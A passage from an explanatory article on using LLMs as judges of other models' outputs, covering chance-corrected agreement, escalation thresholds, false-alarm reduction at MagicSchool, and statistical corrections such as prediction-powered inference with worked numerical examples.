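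- **Stability:** score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Agreement with people:** compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
- **Several judges:** run at least two different models on the same output, and consider giving each criterion to a separate judge so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

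Correcting agreement for chance matters most when nearly all the items are good, because a lenient judge then looks accurate. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96 per cent of the time but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. If 90 per cent of the feedback were valid, a model with exactly these rates would agree with people on 88.9 per cent of items, but its kappa would be only about 0.25.

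Google suggests that checking for consensus between models can help teams notice when evaluations are getting worse, without immediate human review. This works if one model changes and the other doesn't, but it can't reveal errors that both models make.

#### Checking the human labels

The reference labels should all come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on judges for self-improving AI agents, experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The agreement figures for those 39 sets therefore measure agreement with another model.

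Models can help find mistakes in human labels. Suppose people label 300 items that each have two possible labels and get 95 per cent right, while the judge gets 85 per cent right and makes errors independently of them. They would disagree on about 56 items. Carefully rechecking those items would correct about 13 human mistakes and miss about 2 that the judge also made. The judge's accuracy, measured against the human labels, would rise from 81.5 to 85.8 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 85 per cent.

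If people and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, more of those mistakes will go unnoticed, and the judge will look better than it is. Relabelling some of the items on which they agree would also expose this problem. The second rater should not know the judge's verdict, because GPT-4's suggestions strongly swayed the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

### Escalation

With escalation, models decide the easier items and people decide the rest. The evaluator has to choose a signal for sending items to people, such as low confidence, disagreement between judges or a rejection by the meta-judge, and set a threshold for it.

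#### Setting the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a specified rate. Their method has four steps:

1. The judge compares two answers up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences in the prompt. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the preferred answer.
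2. People label a random calibration set, usually of 500 items.
3. The evaluator starts with a very high threshold and lowers it gradually. At each step, the evaluator calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the human labels, and stops before the limit exceeds the target.
4. The judge's verdict stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise a stronger model judges the item, with a threshold of its own. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

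Using an upper limit on the disagreement rate protects against a calibration set that has unusually low disagreement by chance. If 30 of 300 accepted verdicts disagree with people, the observed rate is 10 per cent, but the 90 per cent upper limit is about 12.6 per cent, so the threshold would meet a target of 85 per cent agreement but not 88 per cent.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, all from 2023. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78 per cent of pairs. With a target of 85 per cent agreement, the three-model system gave verdicts on 63.2 per cent of pairs and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data, as designed. A simpler rule accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever the model's own probability was at least 85 per cent. GPT-4 was overconfident, so this rule met the target in only 0.1 per cent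 of the splits.

The method can use a meta-judge's score in place of the judge's confidence. The guarantee holds for any score, as long as agreement with people generally rises with it. An evaluator could therefore set the threshold from human labels instead of using Li and colleagues' fixed 4.5. With a poor meta-judge, the guarantee would still hold, but few verdicts would pass the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items come from the same source as the new ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on another group's, it still met its targets more than 90 per cent of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. A new task or a different group of users could be a larger change than a switch of chatbots.

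#### What reaches the human raters

Jung and colleagues' system declines to judge a pair when no model is confident. Sending those pairs to people would be a natural next step, but at the 85 per cent target they would have to label 3,680 of every 10,000. Many of these would be contested, so a single rater may not be enough to settle them. In a test with a 90 per cent target, an average of 81.5 per cent of raters chose the majority answer on pairs the system declined to judge, compared with 90.2 per cent on the others.

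Disagreement between models can also determine which cases go to a person. *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduces ScaleEval, a system that produces reference labels for testing judges. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo first compare two answers independently, then read one another's reasons and may revise their judgments. If they still disagree after the last round, a person reads their assessments and decides.

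Chern and colleagues compared the results with experts' choices in 12 tests of 30 comparisons each. Agreement ranged from 60 to 87 per cent and averaged 76 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo alone averaged 65 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the people who settled the models' disagreements. These people read the models' arguments before deciding, so their decisions were not independent of the models.

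#### Why people should also see accepted items

In ScaleEval, people don't see a comparison when all three models agree, even if all three are wrong. Every escalation system has this gap. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 items, and the meta-judge repeats 60 per cent of those errors and rejects 10 per cent of the right verdicts. People then review the 1,300 rejected verdicts. Even if they correct all 400 errors there, another 600 remain among the 8,700 accepted verdicts, which they don't review.

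If LLM judges repeat a model's errors, checking whether they disagree with the model won't flag those errors for human review. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 errors that Decider, a low-cost model similar to Jev, had made with high confidence. The median score of three LLM judges matched Decider's wrong answer on 73 of them. A system that sent cases to people only when the median differed from Decider's answer would have sent them 11 of the 84 errors.

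The remedy is to add a random sample of accepted verdicts to the raters' work, without telling them which items those are. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain about 21 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 7 per cent, plus or minus 3 percentage points. Most of the 600 errors will fall outside the sample, but it will show that they exist, and the raters' reasons may reveal a pattern of errors that a better rubric could fix.

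#### When failures are rare

Escalation can also overwhelm people with false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is bad, a judge that catches every bad response and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones will raise about 11 flags per 1,000 responses, and about 10 of those will be false.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges used by MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. The judges evaluate responses after they have been sent, and analysts review the flagged ones to decide whether the product needs changing. Over six months, the judges failed 140,000 responses in 2.5 million evaluations. Another LLM judge re-examined these failures and confirmed only 6 per cent of them.

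The team changed three things:

- **Repeated runs:** for 16 of the judges, the same model applied the same rubric three to five times, and the system raised a flag only if every run failed the response.
- **Judge models:** the team chose between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each kind of failure.
- **Rubrics:** many rubrics now required a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. One original rubric had failed any response with three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also corrected the student's mistakes.

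They compared the old and new systems on 2,482 artificial conversations designed to be difficult.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, which is too large a drop to be an artefact of the test. The exact precision figures are less certain because people checked all 88 later flags by hand, whereas fixed rules decided some of the earlier ones. The team also used the same conversations to choose its settings.

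For three of the judges, the team at first changed only the number of runs, from one to three, and flags fell by only about 40 per cent on average. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of responses and its errors are independent, all three runs should flag the same good response less than once in 100,000 times, so most of the false alarms evidently recurred from run to run. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes contributed most to the improvement.

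Requiring every run to flag a failure also makes the system more likely to miss a real one. If each run catches a failure 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five runs will all catch it only 59 per cent of the time. To check for this, the team wrote 570 responses with severe, obvious failures, and the new system caught every one. That result doesn't extend to milder failures. For the kinds of failure with only 12 test cases, even a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5 per cent.

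In the Singapore project, by contrast, the judges missed failures, so the project flagged feedback if at least 4 of the 14 models marked it invalid. This rule cut the largest error from 14.8 per cent under majority voting to 2.8 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to know which kind of error is more common before they choose how to combine verdicts.

A random sample of accepted items is of limited use when failures are rare. If people check 300 items and find no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean many bad responses in a service with millions of messages a month. Artificial failures and users' complaints can provide some of the missing information, but neither gives the overall failure rate.

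### Statistical correction

An evaluator can use a small random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers it rates acceptable, even if its verdicts on individual items aren't all reliable. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

Let *f* be the judge's score for an item and *y* the human label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge scores all *N* items, and people label a random *n* of them. The estimate is

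(mean of *f* over all *N* items) + (mean of *y* − *f* over the *n* labelled items).

If the judge passes 54 per cent of all items, and people pass 4 percentage points fewer than the judge on the labelled sample, the estimate is 50 per cent. Apart from sampling error, it is correct however biased the judge is. A better judge makes it more precise, because the variance is approximately

Var(*f*) / *N* + Var(*y* − *f*) / *n*.

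#### What a meta-judge adds, in human labels

In an example with 10,000 items, 300 human labels and a true pass rate of 50 per cent, a judge agrees with people on 85 per cent of items and makes equal numbers of errors in each direction. The difference *y* − *f* is 0 where they agree and either 1 or −1 elsewhere, so its variance is 0.15. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.25/10,000 + 0.15/300 = 0.000525. An estimate from *n* human labels alone has a variance of 0.25/*n*, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from 0.25/0.000525, or about 476, human labels.

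If a meta-judge raises agreement to 90 per cent by correcting verdicts, the estimate is as precise as one from 698 human labels. That assumption is demanding, because a meta-judge that corrected 60 per cent of the wrong verdicts would still have to overturn fewer than 5 per cent of the right ones. The table also includes the meta-judge from earlier examples, which rejects half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the right ones.

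| Scores used with the 300 labels | Worth in human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | ±5.7 points |
| Judge, 85% agreement | 476 | ±4.5 |
| Judge, with rejected verdicts reversed | 448 | ±4.6 |
| Judge, with rejected verdicts scored 0.5 | 618 | ±3.9 |
| Judge and meta-judge, 90% agreement | 698 | ±3.7 |

Reversing the verdicts this meta-judge rejects lowers agreement to 84 per cent and makes the estimate worse, but scoring them 0.5 makes the estimate much better. Only about half of the rejected verdicts are right, so a score halfway between pass and fail represents them well. A meta-judge that makes too many errors to be trusted to overwrite verdicts can therefore still improve an average without dropping any items.

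The increase from 476 to 698 is worth about 220 labels, but an evaluator could match it by buying only 150 more, because each new label also improves the correction of the original judge. With that judge alone, 450 labels would be as precise as 300 with the meta-judge. At the prices in the earlier cost example, one meta-judge costs $168 for 10,000 items and two cost $336. The 150 labels would cost $150 at $1 each, or about $1,380 at the rate for Rwandan clinicians. At these prices, adding a meta-judge would save money only if the labels came from the clinicians, and only if it did raise agreement to 90 per cent.

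The advantage can disappear when failures are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of items fail and the judge agrees with people on 97 per cent, again with no average bias. Combining the judge's scores with the 300 human labels then gives an estimate only as precise as about 192 human labels would give alone, because the judge's disagreements with people, on 3 per cent of items, add more variation than the failures themselves. The evaluator would do better to use the 300 labels and ignore the judge.

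A refinement avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight, which is lower for a less informative judge. With the best weight, the estimate in the rare-failure case is worth about 317 labels, slightly more than the 300 that people supplied. In the main example, the best weights raise the estimate's worth from 476 to 572 labels without the meta-judge and from 698 to 791 with it, so the meta-judge still adds about 220.

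#### Why accepted items are not a random sample

The correction fails if the evaluator averages only the verdicts that the meta-judge accepted. Suppose half of the 10,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and a chatbot passes 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall pass rate is 50 per cent. If the meta-judge accepts 90 per cent of the verdicts on easy questions and 50 per cent of those on hard ones, the chatbot's pass rate among accepted items is about 59 per cent, even if every accepted verdict is right.

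To reveal the problem, people have to label a random sample of all 10,000 items, including those whose verdicts the meta-judge rejected. Labels on accepted items alone would confirm the 59 per cent, which is correct for those items. An evaluator who labels a larger share of the rejected items than of the accepted ones must weight the results to restore the original proportions.

#### Recalibrating after a change

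The correction applies only to the combination of models, prompts and thresholds that produced the scores. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 per cent in a single day. If people would have passed 98 per cent of the responses, the old correction of 1 point would have raised the new score only to 12 per cent. Running the new judge on the labelled items would have given a correction of 87 points and brought the estimate back to 98 per cent.

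The new judge can produce a corrected estimate that is right on average but too imprecise to be useful. With 300 human labels and 10,000 scored items, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for the human labels alone.

Switching to a different judge model can change how many items cross the threshold for human review. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate failures in AI coding sessions as more severe than Claude Sonnet and Opus models did.

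Recalibration doesn't always require new human labels. If only the judge or the meta-judge changes, the evaluator can run the new version on items people have already labelled, which costs a few dollars for 300 items. If the AI system under evaluation has changed, new labels are necessary because people labelled its old outputs. They are also necessary if someone used the old labels to tune the new prompts.

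#### Correcting with known error rates

An evaluator can instead estimate how often the judge passes good and bad items. If *p* is the true pass rate, TPR the share of good items that the judge passes and FPR the share of bad items that it passes, the judge's own pass rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (judge's pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For a judge like those in the Singapore project, with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75, a pass rate of 93.9 per cent implies that 90 per cent of items are good. But this estimate is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the evaluator had measured the FPR as 0.70, the estimate would be 91.9 per cent. The rates can also change with the items, since a judge may miss more errors on hard questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents an estimator that includes both rates, and a version that lets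 them vary between groups of items.

The Singapore project tried a related method, which AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes. To correct for the judges' biases, the project fitted a regression to human labels for the outputs of five models. The regression cut the largest error to 1.2 per cent, less than half the error of the rule requiring 4 of 14 votes. The labelling took about 200 hours of human work.

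#### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction method can more than halve the number of human or other ground-truth labels needed.

When answers are marked right or wrong, the limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited judged items and the best weight, *n* human labels are worth *n* / (1 − ρ²). Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge marks 90 per cent of those answers correctly, whether they are right or wrong overall. If the judge's errors are split equally between passing wrong answers and failing right ones, ρ² is about 0.20, so 300 labels are worth 374. In the best case, the judge errs only by failing right answers, so ρ² is 0.44 and the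 300 labels are worth 540. As both accuracies rise together towards 100 per cent, the best case approaches 600, twice the number of labels.

The limit doesn't apply to the main example, in which the model passed 50 per cent of items and the judge was right about 85 per cent of them. The limit matters most for the newest and strongest models, which may be more accurate than any available judge. For those models, a meta-judge can help only within the same limit, unless the combined verdicts are more accurate than the model's own answers. That is possible on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it, or where the judge has information the model lacked, such as an answer key or the results of running a program.
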